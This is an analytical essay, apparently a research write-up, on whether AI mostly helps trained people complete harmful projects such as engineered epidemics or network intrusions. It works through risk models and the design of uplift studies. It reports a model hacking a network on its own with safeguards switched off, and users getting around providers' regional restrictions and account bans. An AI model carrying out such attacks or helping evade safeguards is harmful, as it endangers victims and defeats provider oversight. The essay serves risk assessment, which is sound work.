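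GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a member of the public could not expect the same result from using the released version against a real company.

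Under those conditions, the user's skill added nothing to the break-in itself. Outside a test, someone still has to choose a victim, find a model that will cooperate, avoid being caught and turn the access into money or damage. In the operations Anthropic investigated, people generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Keeping that control doesn't always require expertise. Choosing a company to attack takes no training, though selling stolen data without getting arrested probably takes some experience.

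Getting access to a cooperative model may be the largest remaining obstacle for a beginner, and that obstacle may not last. Users can easily remove the safeguards from an open model, and AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If the lag stayed the same, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra in the first half of 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

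If that happens, persistence will matter little for this kind of attack, since almost anyone who wants to break into a network could keep trying for an afternoon. Training would matter less too. The strong claim would then be wrong for hacking, even if it remained plausible for projects that take months in a laboratory.

### What threat reports leave out

Recorded cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it found, and aren't typical. They would be unlikely to include a beginner who asks for help with a weapon, gets a refusal and leaves, or a trained person who saves three weeks on an ordinary fraud.

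A company also sees only what happens on its own service. The Chinese researcher who worked on air defences ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude. A consultant who used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service designed it to run on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't affect the finished system. People careful enough to use only local models don't appear in threat reports. They are probably more skilled than average, so the reports probably understate how much AI helps capable people.

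The large share of state-linked scientists in Anthropic's cases may reflect where the company looked. All five biological cases involved users who had got around its regional restrictions, and the company searched 30 days of activity connected to institutions of adversarial states. That search found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. An American biologist doing similar work at home would have had no regional restrictions to get around and might not have attracted attention.

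Skill and motive are also hard to judge from conversations. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated people, since someone more careful would describe the same work as medical research. A dangerous expert can therefore be hard to tell from a harmless scientist, especially a secretive one. Malicious beginners are easier to identify than malicious experts, whatever the true numbers of each.

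Most of the cases also involved models that are no longer the best. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Newer models might add more skill or save more time than these cases suggest.

### Whether anyone had lost interest before

No case in these reports clearly shows someone whose motivation came and went. Nearly everyone had an outside reason to continue, such as a salary, a contract or the prospect of money. A scientist who is bored with a state project still has to go to work, so AI's effect on that scientist is weak evidence of how it would affect someone who could drop the work without consequences.

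The French-speaking hacktivist is the nearest candidate for someone who struggles to finish things. They seem to have worked alone for a political cause, apparently without pay. But they broke into 14 organisations, which doesn't obviously suggest trouble finishing. Anthropic presents the campaign as an example of what small, "well-motivated" operations can achieve, and doesn't mention any earlier abandoned attempts.

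A propaganda operation in Bangladesh suggests how AI might help someone whose motivation comes and goes. One person wrote a program that used Claude to produce false news in batches of 15 headlines and three stories, and a second program to schedule the resulting videos weeks ahead. Once running, the system needed little attention. Someone could build a system like this during two weeks of enthusiasm and let it run long after they lost interest, so AI could sustain a long campaign without making the person any more persistent.

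Anthropic doesn't say that this happened in Bangladesh, where the operator kept up the work using 29 accounts. It also found no evidence that the false stories reached a wide audience. An operator can finish a project without causing harm with it, and most of the influence campaigns in the report attracted little or no genuine interest.

People who had given up before would be hard to spot even if they were common. Suppose a programmer abandoned an attack tool in 2023 and finished it with AI in 2026. The AI company would see a capable person writing a program, but would have no record that they had given up three years earlier. If the programmer stopped again, the company couldn't tell whether they had lost interest or moved to another model.

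The absence of such people from threat reports is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis. It is still some evidence, at least for hacking, because companies have investigated many hackers and a few might have mentioned returning to an old project. Anthropic reports no such remark but doesn't say whether its investigators looked for one.

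## How many people have the skill and how many would try

Threat reports describe people whom a company caught using AI to do harm. We can't tell from them how many trained people would want to cause mass harm, and the hypothesis depends on that number. Its first premise is that some trained people have this intent, at least at times, and its conclusion is that they account for most of the risk AI adds. If hardly any trained people have this intent, it matters little how many more of them would finish with AI's help.

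### Whether training holds people back

Schneier writes on Schneier on Security that any doctor could explain how to poison someone and any bridge engineer how to bring down a bridge, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He attributes this to the long process of learning a profession, which also instils a moral code. People who get the same ability from an AI model skip that process and often belong to no profession whose norms would restrain them.

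The essay gives no figures, and trained attackers could be rare for other reasons. One reader commented that teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous, in which case training filters people rather than making them more ethical. Professionals also have more to lose by going to prison. The explanation matters because people's intent can change. A moral code or a good career might still restrain a scientist who develops a grievance at 50, but screening during training would miss that person.

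Figures that Righetti collected on other rare kinds of violence allow a rough check. Despite their long professional training, airline pilots attempted murder-suicide about once per three million pilot-years between 1970 and 2024. That is about four times the rate of mass shootings in the United States, which happened about once per 12 million adult-years. There were only six pilots and the crimes are very different, so the comparison can't show that training has no effect. But it fits the part of the hypothesis about how long someone has to stay willing, because a pilot can act within minutes.

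### The head count

Righetti's estimates quantify the argument that beginners matter more because there are so many of them. About 150,000 people in the world have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to equip themselves for an attack. Another 20 million people with science degrees and 200 million people without one could afford it. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause an epidemic, that would be 200 people without a science degree, 20 science graduates and probably no biologists with doctorates.

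Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also reasons from large numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He would bet against biological attacks happening the instant they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time" (quoted by Parekh in *AI*).

Amodei also thinks that new abilities can create new motives. As biology advances, an attacker might be able to target people of a particular ancestry, which could appeal to someone who doesn't want to kill at random. A simple head count leaves this out because the number of people with intent is treated as fixed. If new tools can create intent among the public, they can also create it among trained people, who would probably be the first to notice what had become possible.

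A head count also leaves out the difficulty of the work. Righetti's model, which builds on earlier ones including a 2020 model by Sandberg and Nelson, treats an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so small differences in skill at each step lead to large differences in overall success. In one of Righetti's rough checks, a laboratory procedure has 14 hard steps. Someone who fails at 3% of steps, about the rate of complications in surgery, completes all 14 about 65% of the time. With an 11% failure rate, like that of beginners learning to use ultrasound, the chance of completing them all falls to about 20%.

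The gap is much wider when the steps are harder. Righetti takes failure rates of 16% per step for an expert and 64% for a beginner from a general method for estimating human error. At those rates, the expert succeeds 9% of the time and the beginner less than once in a million attempts. The expert is then about 140,000 times as likely to succeed, which more than makes up for any difference in the number of experts and beginners.

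By the same arithmetic, AI could shrink the expert's advantage. If a tool did seven of the 14 steps without error, the expert would be only about 380 times as likely to succeed as the beginner. Doing some steps for everyone therefore helps beginners far more than experts if the steps are independent. In practice they aren't fully independent, because someone who completes the first few is more likely to complete the rest.

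### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Trained people do sometimes intend to cause mass harm. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that turned to sarin after its biological weapons failed. The cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Rose Hadshar looked for groups since 1970 that might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to, and found only one strong candidate, Aum, and six other possible ones.

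Aum is good evidence for the first premise but not for the idea that trained people mostly fail by losing interest. Its attempts to grow the bacteria that cause botulism probably failed because it couldn't keep its equipment sterile. An AI model that found the fault would have supplied skill, even though the people using it were trained. Aum was also a rich organisation with many members, so it is weak evidence about someone working alone in their spare time.

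The other case is closer to the lone scientist. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The suspect was Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax for the US Army. Righetti notes that he may have wanted to win political support for his anthrax vaccine programme, a very different aim from killing as many people as possible. If Ivins sent the letters, he already had the skill, the material and enough drive to finish, so AI would have added little.

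Righetti names four people since the 1970s whose crimes or writings make it plausible that they would have wanted an epidemic or something close to it. They are Ivins, Aum's Seiichi Endo, Ted Kaczynski (who mailed bombs in a campaign against industrial society) and Eric Harris (who carried out a school shooting). Two of the four, Ivins and Endo, worked on biological agents, a far higher proportion than in the general population. Kaczynski had been a mathematics professor, so he would count as a beginner in biology.

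However, trained people are easier to notice because they get further. An untrained person with the same aim might buy some books, fail to understand them and leave no trace. A trained person who works for two months and then loses interest might not leave one either. Neither Aum nor Ivins resembles the scientist in the hypothesis, whose motivation comes and goes, but such a person would rarely become a famous case.

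### Righetti's model

To compare the groups, we need to combine numbers, skill and intent. Righetti does this for attacks by one to five people who try to cause an epidemic with a virus. The model leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum and other kinds of weapon. It multiplies six quantities:

**expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × rate of trying × chance of an epidemic × deaths**

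Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a known virus under good conditions, given how long they would keep working. Operational success is the share of those people who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection. The rate of trying is the chance that someone sets out to do it in a given year and puts in at least a month's work. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths.

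The table uses the point values in Righetti's summary. In cells with two figures, the second assumes that AI gives substantial help both in the laboratory and with planning. The rows for people able to do it, expected releases, and shares come from multiplying the other rows.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
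| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People able to do it | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Rate of trying, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |
| Share of releases | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

Without AI's help, the expected number of releases is about 0.0087 a year. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the annual risk is about 0.17%. On these figures, biology PhDs account for 70% of that risk, although they would make fewer than 2% of the attempts, or about one every 22 years. Science graduates and others would together make more than two attempts a year and nearly always fail.

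In the AI scenario, the annual risk rises to about 1.4% and the PhDs' share of it falls below a fifth. PhDs become twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory, while science graduates become 11 times as likely and others 10 times. Non-PhDs account for about 90% of the increase in risk.

These calculations use single best guesses. Righetti also ran simulations that draw each quantity from a range, which gave 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. The simulation results differ from the table partly because the summary gives non-PhDs a 33% rate of operational success, while the main text gives them 26%. With the main text's values, the same multiplication gives 0.16% and 1.1%. The summary also mislabels the operational success row as the share of people caught or stopped.

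The scenario assumes a large benefit to beginners, which Righetti defines as a future trial in which AI enables an extra ten in every 100 science graduates to make a virus within three months. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no benefit close to this size with mid-2025 models, though it tested a less demanding set of tasks. The scenario therefore shows what would follow if the fourth premise were false and AI did overcome beginners' lack of skill.

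### What happens if more people finish

The same figures show how the risk would change if the hypothesis were true. Each row below changes only the quantities named. The rest keep their values without AI, except in the last three rows, where they keep their values from the AI scenario.

| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic | PhDs' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 70% |
| Everyone's laboratory success doubles | 0.35% | 70% |
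| Only PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.29% | 82% |
| PhDs always succeed in the laboratory | 0.66% | 92% |
| PhDs always succeed in the laboratory and outside it | 0.95% | 94% |
| Righetti's AI scenario | 1.4% | 18% |
| AI scenario, with nobody more likely to try | 0.81% | 30% |
| AI scenario, with PhDs five times as likely to try | 2.3% | 52% |

If AI makes everyone twice as likely to finish, most of the added risk comes from trained people, as the strong claim says, because they start with 70% of the risk. But a faster project may help less skilled people proportionally more. If AI doubles the PhDs' success rate, non-PhDs would add more risk than PhDs once their own success rate rose to more than 3.3 times its original level.

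A small absolute improvement among beginners can match a large one among PhDs. Raising the science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to about 4% adds as much risk as raising the PhDs' from 20% to 40%. The strong claim is still easier to support here than under the simple head count, which required a trained person to gain more than 100 times as much as each beginner. Here a PhD needs to gain only about seven times as much as a science graduate, because Righetti thinks PhDs are ten times as likely to try and twice as likely to succeed outside the laboratory. Any gain among the 200 million others would increase the gain PhDs need.

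AI can add only so much risk by helping PhDs, because only one trained person tries every 22 years. If AI guaranteed that PhDs succeeded in the laboratory, the annual risk would reach 0.66%. If it also guaranteed their success outside the laboratory, the risk would reach 0.95%, still less than in the scenario where AI teaches beginners.

So if AI also teaches beginners, better completion rates can't make trained people the main source of added epidemic risk unless more of them try. In the AI scenario, PhDs would add as much risk as everyone else only if they became five times as likely to try. Trained people would then make about one attempt every four years.

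If beginners stay blocked, the strong claim can be true without any increase in attempts. All the added risk would then come from trained people, but it would be smaller. Doubling their laboratory success would add 0.12 percentage points a year, a tenth of what the AI scenario adds.

### Why more people might try

Unlike the success rate, the number of people who try is far from any natural limit. Even at 3 per million, the top of Righetti's 90% range for PhDs, an average of fewer than one PhD would try each year. At that rate, if PhDs became no better at the work, the annual risk would be nearly 1.3%.

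In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts only for non-PhDs, reasoning that people may be more willing to try if they know AI has made success much more likely. This doubling accounts for nearly half of the scenario's added risk.

But Righetti's reasoning elsewhere suggests that PhDs should become more willing too. Someone who expects a project to take a year with a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects it to take three months with a 20% chance. So if AI greatly shortens the work for trained people, more of them might start, even if their chance of success barely changes.

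The effects also multiply, so if twice as many PhDs try and each is twice as likely to finish, their contribution quadruples. Righetti found a similar interaction for science graduates. Raising their laboratory success rate to about 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their rate of trying to one per million left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both brought expected deaths above 100,000. An assessment that covers only what AI lets people do would leave out most of that increase.

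The rate of trying also leaves out people who give up within a month. If AI speeds up the early work enough to keep one of them going for longer, the model counts a new attempt, even though the person already had the intent. An apparent increase in intent could therefore be AI multiplying existing motivation.

Someone who tries for two months, stops for a year and tries again could be counted in both years. AI could therefore raise the annual rate of attempts by leading people to resume old projects, even if nobody new forms the intent. Righetti's model has no separate term for resuming, so it can't distinguish people who resume from people trying for the first time.

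### How little anyone knows about the rate of trying

The PhDs' 70% share of the risk without AI depends mostly on the judgement that they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. If they were only as likely to try as the graduates, their share would fall to 19%. If training restrains people, as Schneier argues, it would be lower still.

Righetti gives three reasons for the higher rate: biologists are more likely to think of such an attack, they are more likely to succeed, and Ivins is an example. The first two are plausible, but neither comes with an estimate. In the larger survey, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters estimated annual rates of about one in 100,000 for experts and one in ten million for non-experts. Righetti thought some answers were so high that the respondents may have misread the question, and gave the survey less weight than comparisons with other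 violence.

The model's 11 reviewers disagreed about whether training makes someone more or less likely to try. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, for example because they tend to be better off financially, while two argued the opposite. A reviewer also commented that the personality types common among high-level scientists might make them more susceptible to radicalisation.

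Historical records don't settle how many people would try, either. They list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it, which is at least 30 times the rate of recorded incidents.

Righetti's own figures vary by a similar amount. An appendix's best guess is that a given person has a one in a billion chance of making a serious attempt in a year, a thirtieth of the summary's rate for science graduates. Changing this one disputed number is enough to reverse which group matters more. If the lower figure is right for everyone without a biology PhD, and AI doubles it as in the scenario, people with the PhD would account for about 80% of the risk instead of 18%.

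The category of "science graduates" includes laboratory technicians with years of practice as well as physicists who have never worked with cell cultures. If AI mainly helps the technicians, much of the risk that the model assigns to science graduates comes from people with relevant professional skill. A strong claim about everyone with laboratory experience is easier to defend than one about the 150,000 PhDs alone.

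### Whether trained attackers would do more harm

The comparison so far has covered the chance of an epidemic but not its size. Righetti gives all three groups the same chance of causing an epidemic after a release and the same expected number of deaths. Many reviewers doubted this. The median specialist and the median superforecaster both thought that a release by a PhD and a release by a beginner would have different chances of causing an epidemic. One reviewer commented that molecular biologists could cause 100 to 1,000 times more harm than science graduates.

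This is another way the strong claim could be true. If a PhD's attack caused nine times as many deaths as anyone else's, trained people would account for about half of the deaths that AI adds in Righetti's scenario, without trying any more often. If it caused 100 times as many, they would account for more than 90%. The strong claim's truth could then depend on whether we count epidemics or deaths.

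AI might erode this advantage as well, because some of it comes from knowing which virus to choose. In another scenario, Righetti assumes that AI also helps identify a virus that could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, and people at every skill level benefit equally from the better choice. A trained person would keep an advantage only in work that still depended on their judgement.

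### Hacking estimates

Similar calculations exist for hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine types of attack by attackers ranging from amateurs to state agencies. For each type, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI and elsewhere multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it causes.

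The estimates suggest that the AI of 2025 raised the total risk in seven of the nine cases, and that neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more. All four quantities contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause.

Saving time can also raise risk by letting each attacker make more attempts, a factor with no equivalent in Righetti's model. A criminal who needs six months for an attack can make two attempts a year. If AI cuts that to one month, the same person can make 12. The risk rises even if the number of attackers and the chance of success per attempt stay the same. This applies less to someone planning a single mass-casualty attack, who might not survive or stay free to try again.

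Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the attack types. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. They also disagreed more when the AI abilities were more advanced. As in biology, the least is known about how many people would try and how often, the quantities that a motivation multiplier would change.

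Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The figures date from 2025, before AI models took over whole simulated company networks without human help, so they may overstate how much the attacker's skill matters now.

### Where time and persistence belong in a threat-actor profile

Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent, and proposes writing them down before testing an AI model, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before seeing a trial's results. Zhang's six attributes for describing an attacker include time horizon but not persistence, so a risk model based only on those attributes would leave persistence out.

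Whether a faster project helps someone finish depends on how many hours a week they have, as well as how many weeks they are willing to spend. For example, two chemists with the same training each want to develop a new dye and would give up after 25 weeks. The project needs 600 hours. One chemist has 40 hours a week and finishes in 15 weeks, while the other has ten hours a week and would need 60 weeks. If AI cuts the work to 300 hours, the first chemist finishes sooner, but the second would need 30 weeks and still gives up. If AI cuts it to 250 hours, the second chemist finishes too.

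To represent the hypothesis, a profile would need several entries where Zhang has one. The table lists possible entries and how each relates to Righetti's model.

| Entry | What an analyst would specify | Place in Righetti's model |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Hours a week the person can spare | No separate term |
| Deadline | Date after which the project loses its point | No separate term |
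| Persistence | Share of such people still working after a given number of months | Part of laboratory success |
| Intent | How often the wish to cause harm appears, and how long it lasts | Part of the rate of trying |
| Resuming | Chance that someone returns to an abandoned project | No separate term |

Available time and persistence need separate entries because AI can save hours for someone who is busy and make the work less tedious for someone who gets bored. An analyst who combines the two into a single time horizon, such as six months, can't predict either effect.

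Separate entries would also make the usual labels more precise. "Expert" could describe a full-time researcher with a salary and colleagues, or a former researcher who works alone and drops most projects after a few weeks. Righetti's model gives both the same laboratory success rate because it uses the same persistence curve for everyone. The hypothesis is about the second person, since an employer or a state may already keep the first one working.

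There is little data for most of these entries, especially for how many people resume a project they abandoned. An analyst could still estimate a range and see how much it changes the result. Suppose that between one and 20 of every 100 trained people who abandon a project would return to it within five years if the remaining work were half as long. If everyone who returned finished, the same model would add 20 times as many completed projects at the top of that range as at the bottom.

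Resuming an old project matters most with open models, which are Zhang's main concern because a developer can't recall one after release. If a company discovers a danger in a closed model, it can withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards before someone returns to a project. But someone who has downloaded an open model can put the work aside for two years and resume it with the same model or a better one released since.

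## How to design a study that can detect finished projects

Existing trials can't show how long trained people persist or how often they resume a project, because the way researchers run them keeps people working. For the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues accepted only people who were free for all eight weeks, paid them by the hour and scheduled a session every weekday. The average participant attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Someone who would have given up after three weeks at home had a wage, a timetable and a place to go. AI might have kept that person going at home, but it could make little difference to persistence in a trial where almost everyone stayed anyway.

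The trial's lack of a significant effect is therefore not evidence against a motivation multiplier. A clear benefit wouldn't have been good evidence for one either, because when a study has a fixed end date, saving time can be mistaken for gaining skill, as in Anthropic's 16-hour protocol trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend adding constraints such as a time limit so that fewer people succeed without AI. This makes a difference between the groups easier to detect but harder to attribute to skill.

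The analysis can also hide whether participants persisted. Hong and colleagues repeated their comparison with only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions. Among them, 80% of those with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This result helps show what AI does for people who keep attending, but a study of giving up would also need to include the 25 people who attended fewer sessions.

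### What the guidance says about motivation

Recent guidance on uplift studies mostly treats motivation as a fixed trait of the attacker that a study should imitate. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or specialists, whose motivations and constraints "differ systematically from those of real-world adversaries". The results then depend on how well the incentives and instructions make up for these differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, suggests matching payment to the motivation of persistent threat actors.

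Some definitions of uplift also take motivation for granted. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as "the marginal advantage a determined user gains" from a model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, asks whether AI improves "a user's ability to carry out tasks" compared with a status quo such as the internet. Neither definition clearly covers someone who already had the ability and finished only because AI made the work less tedious.

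Vaccaro and colleagues come closer when they ask how AI improves performance. It might give people information they lack (a skill multiplier) or speed up work they could do more slowly without it (a time multiplier). They leave room for other mechanisms, and motivation could be one. They also want funders to pay for studies that follow users across several generations of models, which would suit research on persistence.

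*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against relying on speed as a measure, because a model can make people faster without making them more skilled. But speed matters to the hypothesis that AI helps capable people finish, so a study should measure speed and skill and report them separately. The same guidelines give a good reason to randomise access to AI. Early adopters may already be more motivated, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could mistake the effect of their motivation for an effect of AI.

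### A crossover study of trained people

One proposal made after the Active Site trial was a crossover study of trained people. Each person would do one task with only the internet and another of similar difficulty with both the internet and AI. Half would start with AI and half without it, so that practice and tiredness affected both conditions about equally. Researchers would also group people by experience, for instance looking separately at postdoctoral researchers with two to five years in the job.

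A crossover design compares each person with themselves, so the large differences between trained people matter less. It also needs far fewer people. If people's times on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7, a crossover with 15 people gives as precise an estimate as a trial that splits 100 people into two groups. Vaccaro and colleagues list one misuse study that compared people with themselves, in which Meta had 62 of its staff attempt a hacking challenge.

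A crossover study would mainly measure how much AI speeds people up, which we need to know to evaluate the hypothesis. Suppose AI cut the time trained people spend on a laboratory task by 40%, making them 1.67 times as fast. If it sped up a whole year-long project by the same factor, the share of people who finish would rise from 8% to about 13% on Righetti's persistence curve.

But the design can't show whether people would have given up, since each task is short and the researchers are waiting for the result. Even with longer tasks, it would measure persistence poorly. A person can't finish the same stalled project twice, so each participant would need two projects neglected for similar reasons. People who start with AI may also behave differently once they lose it. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, they tended to skip more problems than people who had never had it. If trained people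 reacted the same way, those who began with AI would give up sooner in the second half, and the study would overstate AI's benefit.

### Paying people to finish

Another proposal was to offer a large bonus for completing the task, so that participants would try about as hard as a determined terrorist. This is sensible for measuring how much a determined person could do with AI, but wrong for testing a motivation multiplier, because the bonus supplies the motivation. If the bonus keeps 95% of the control group working to the end, AI can raise that share by at most five percentage points.

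Payment also affects who takes part and how they behave. Romero-Severson and colleagues considered paying people "to emulate the motivation that a malicious actor might have", but warned that this could attract participants who mainly want the money. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, cut the pay in its study of software developers from $150 to $50 an hour and believes this changed who joined (METR 2026). Paskov and colleagues note that strong incentives might tempt people in the control group to use AI secretly.

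It would be better to randomise the bonus as well, which would create four groups, with or without AI and with or without a bonus. Suppose AI raised the completion rate from 8% to 16% among people with no bonus, but only from 60% to 62% among people with a large one. That would suggest that AI and the bonus both worked by making up for a lack of persistence. If AI helped just as much among people with a large bonus, skill would be the more likely explanation. The drawback is that detecting a difference between AI's effects with and without a bonus takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in an ordinary two-group trial.

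### A harmless study of abandoned projects

Researchers could study giving up on projects more directly by recruiting trained people who each have a stalled one, such as a half-written application, an unfinished statistical analysis or a design for a boat. They would give half of these people, chosen at random, access to AI and check a year later who had finished.

Each volunteer should have an unfinished project whose result they still want but which they have not touched for, say, three months. They should have finished something similar before, which makes a lack of skill a less likely reason for the delay. Before randomisation, a specialist would check that the volunteer could do the remaining steps and estimate how many hours they would take. Everyone would also write down in advance what "finished" means, so that nobody could lower the standard later.

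Finding a control group would be difficult. Many developers declined to join METR's study because they did not want to work without AI, and METR thinks this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. The problem could be worse in a study of motivation, since the people who refuse to work without AI may be the ones it motivates most. Researchers could instead let all participants keep their current tools and give half the participants a subscription to the best available agent. This would measure the effect of better AI, which is probably smaller than the effect of having AI at all. Promising the control group the same subscription a year later might persuade more people to join, but it would give that group a reason to put off the work until then.

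Volunteers would not be paid for making progress, but they might get a small fixed payment for answering questions, whether or not they had worked on the project. Even a monthly questionnaire could remind people to get back to work, so researchers should contact them rarely and use automatic records where possible, such as file modification dates.

Participants must be free to drop the project and return to it, but researchers should keep following those who drop it. Otherwise, people who give up may also stop replying, and those given a free AI subscription may feel more obliged to reply. The AI group could then appear to have more finishers only because more of its members replied. To be cautious, researchers would count anyone who stopped replying as not having finished, then check how much the result would change if some of them had.

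The study should last at least a year. On Righetti's curve, half of those who put in a month would still be working after two months, so an eight-week study would end before anyone knew whether they would finish. A longer study also leaves time for people to lose interest and come back.

Researchers would record every time a participant stops or returns to the project, the hours worked and the share of the remaining work completed. They should log an agent's running time separately from the person's working time, because someone might spend ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night. METR couldn't measure time reliably for developers who ran several agents at once.

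Researchers could use these records to start to separate the effect of saved time from the effect of added motivation. The table gives invented averages for groups whose projects all had about 100 hours of work left.

| Group | Hours worked before finishing or stopping | Share of remaining work done | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 40% | None |
| With AI, first possible result | 40 | 80% | Saved time |
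| With AI, second possible result | 80 | 80% | Added motivation |
| With AI, third possible result | 60 | 100% | Both |

The averages have to include everyone in each group. If AI keeps slow workers from quitting, the people who finish with AI could average more hours than those who finish without it, even if AI saved time for everyone who used it.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which AI does the task alone. In this study, researchers could give an agent copies of some of the projects and a single instruction to finish them. If it succeeded, the volunteers with AI would have needed very little persistence, so their results would be weak evidence about projects that still require months of human work.

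Volunteers would know whether they had received the new agent, and excitement about it might lead some of them to resume their projects. Paskov and colleagues say a study can try to remove such expectations or accept them as part of how people really use AI. If the study is measuring a motivation multiplier, these expectations are part of the effect. Researchers could test how much of the effect depends on belief by giving some of the AI group an older model without telling participants which model they had, provided everyone agreed to this beforehand.

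### Measuring when people give up

A count of finishers after a year leaves out most of this information. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, also accounts for when each person finished, and it can include people the researchers observed for only part of the study.

Suppose ten people start and one gives up in the first month, which leaves 90%. Four of the remaining nine joined so late that the study ends before their second month. One of the other five gives up in the second month, so the estimated share still working is 80% of 90%, or 72%. This estimate includes the four late joiners for the month they were observed, without guessing what they did next.

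The hazard is the rate at which people who are still working give up. If 100 people are working at the start of a week and ten give up during it, the hazard is about 10% a week. The hazard ratio is the AI group's hazard divided by the control group's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.5 means that people still working in the AI group are half as likely to give up in any short period as those still working in the control group.

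A constant hazard ratio has a large effect over time. On Righetti's curve, 8% of people are still working after a year. A hazard ratio of 0.5 throughout would raise that share to about 28%, the square root of 0.08.

A single hazard ratio can also mislead. If everyone lasted exactly twice as long before giving up, nobody would leave in the second month, and the people who remained would then leave at the same rate as the control group. The hazard ratio would be 0 for a month and 1 afterwards, so an average would describe neither period. Researchers should therefore publish the full curves as well as the ratio.

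Finishing and giving up need separate curves, because someone who finishes can no longer give up. A study of abandoned projects should count people who quit as not having finished, as Hong and colleagues did in their main analysis. In their analysis of time to success, they instead treated people who quit like late joiners, as if their later progress had simply gone unobserved. That analysis estimates how soon people would have succeeded if everyone had stayed, which is reasonable for studying skill but removes the effect of quitting.

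Before they see the data, researchers should also decide when a pause counts as giving up, such as after eight weeks without any work. They can then analyse returns in the same way, with a hazard ratio above 1 meaning that AI brought people back sooner.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose AI doubles the completion rate from 8% to 16%, as in the earlier example of a year-long project that becomes twice as fast. A standard formula gives the number of people needed:

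**people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the completion rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if AI has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.08 and 0.16, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.208 ÷ 0.0064, or about 255 people per group. A slightly more cautious version gives 258, so the study needs about 260 per group, or 520 in total. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants.

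The number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Finish without AI | Finish with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16% | 260 |
| 8% | 12% | 880 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |

The third row matches the earlier laboratory project that AI shortened only slightly. A study of that size is hardly practical, so it makes sense to start with projects that people can do entirely on a computer. The last row shows that a doubling is much easier to detect when more people finish even without AI. Researchers could raise that number by choosing projects with only two or three months of work left, but they would then learn less about projects that take a year.

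If a fifth of the volunteers drop out, researchers must recruit about 325 per group to keep 260. If a quarter of the control group gets equally good AI elsewhere, the group's completion rate rises to 10%, and the study needs about 490 per group.

Stricter statistical standards require more participants. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the 260 to about 430. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to keep the 5% rate but want 95% power, which takes about 420, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. However, their example of the smallest effect worth detecting is a fivefold improvement. A study designed to detect a rise from 8% to 40% would need only about 40 people per group, but it would miss a doubling about four times in five.

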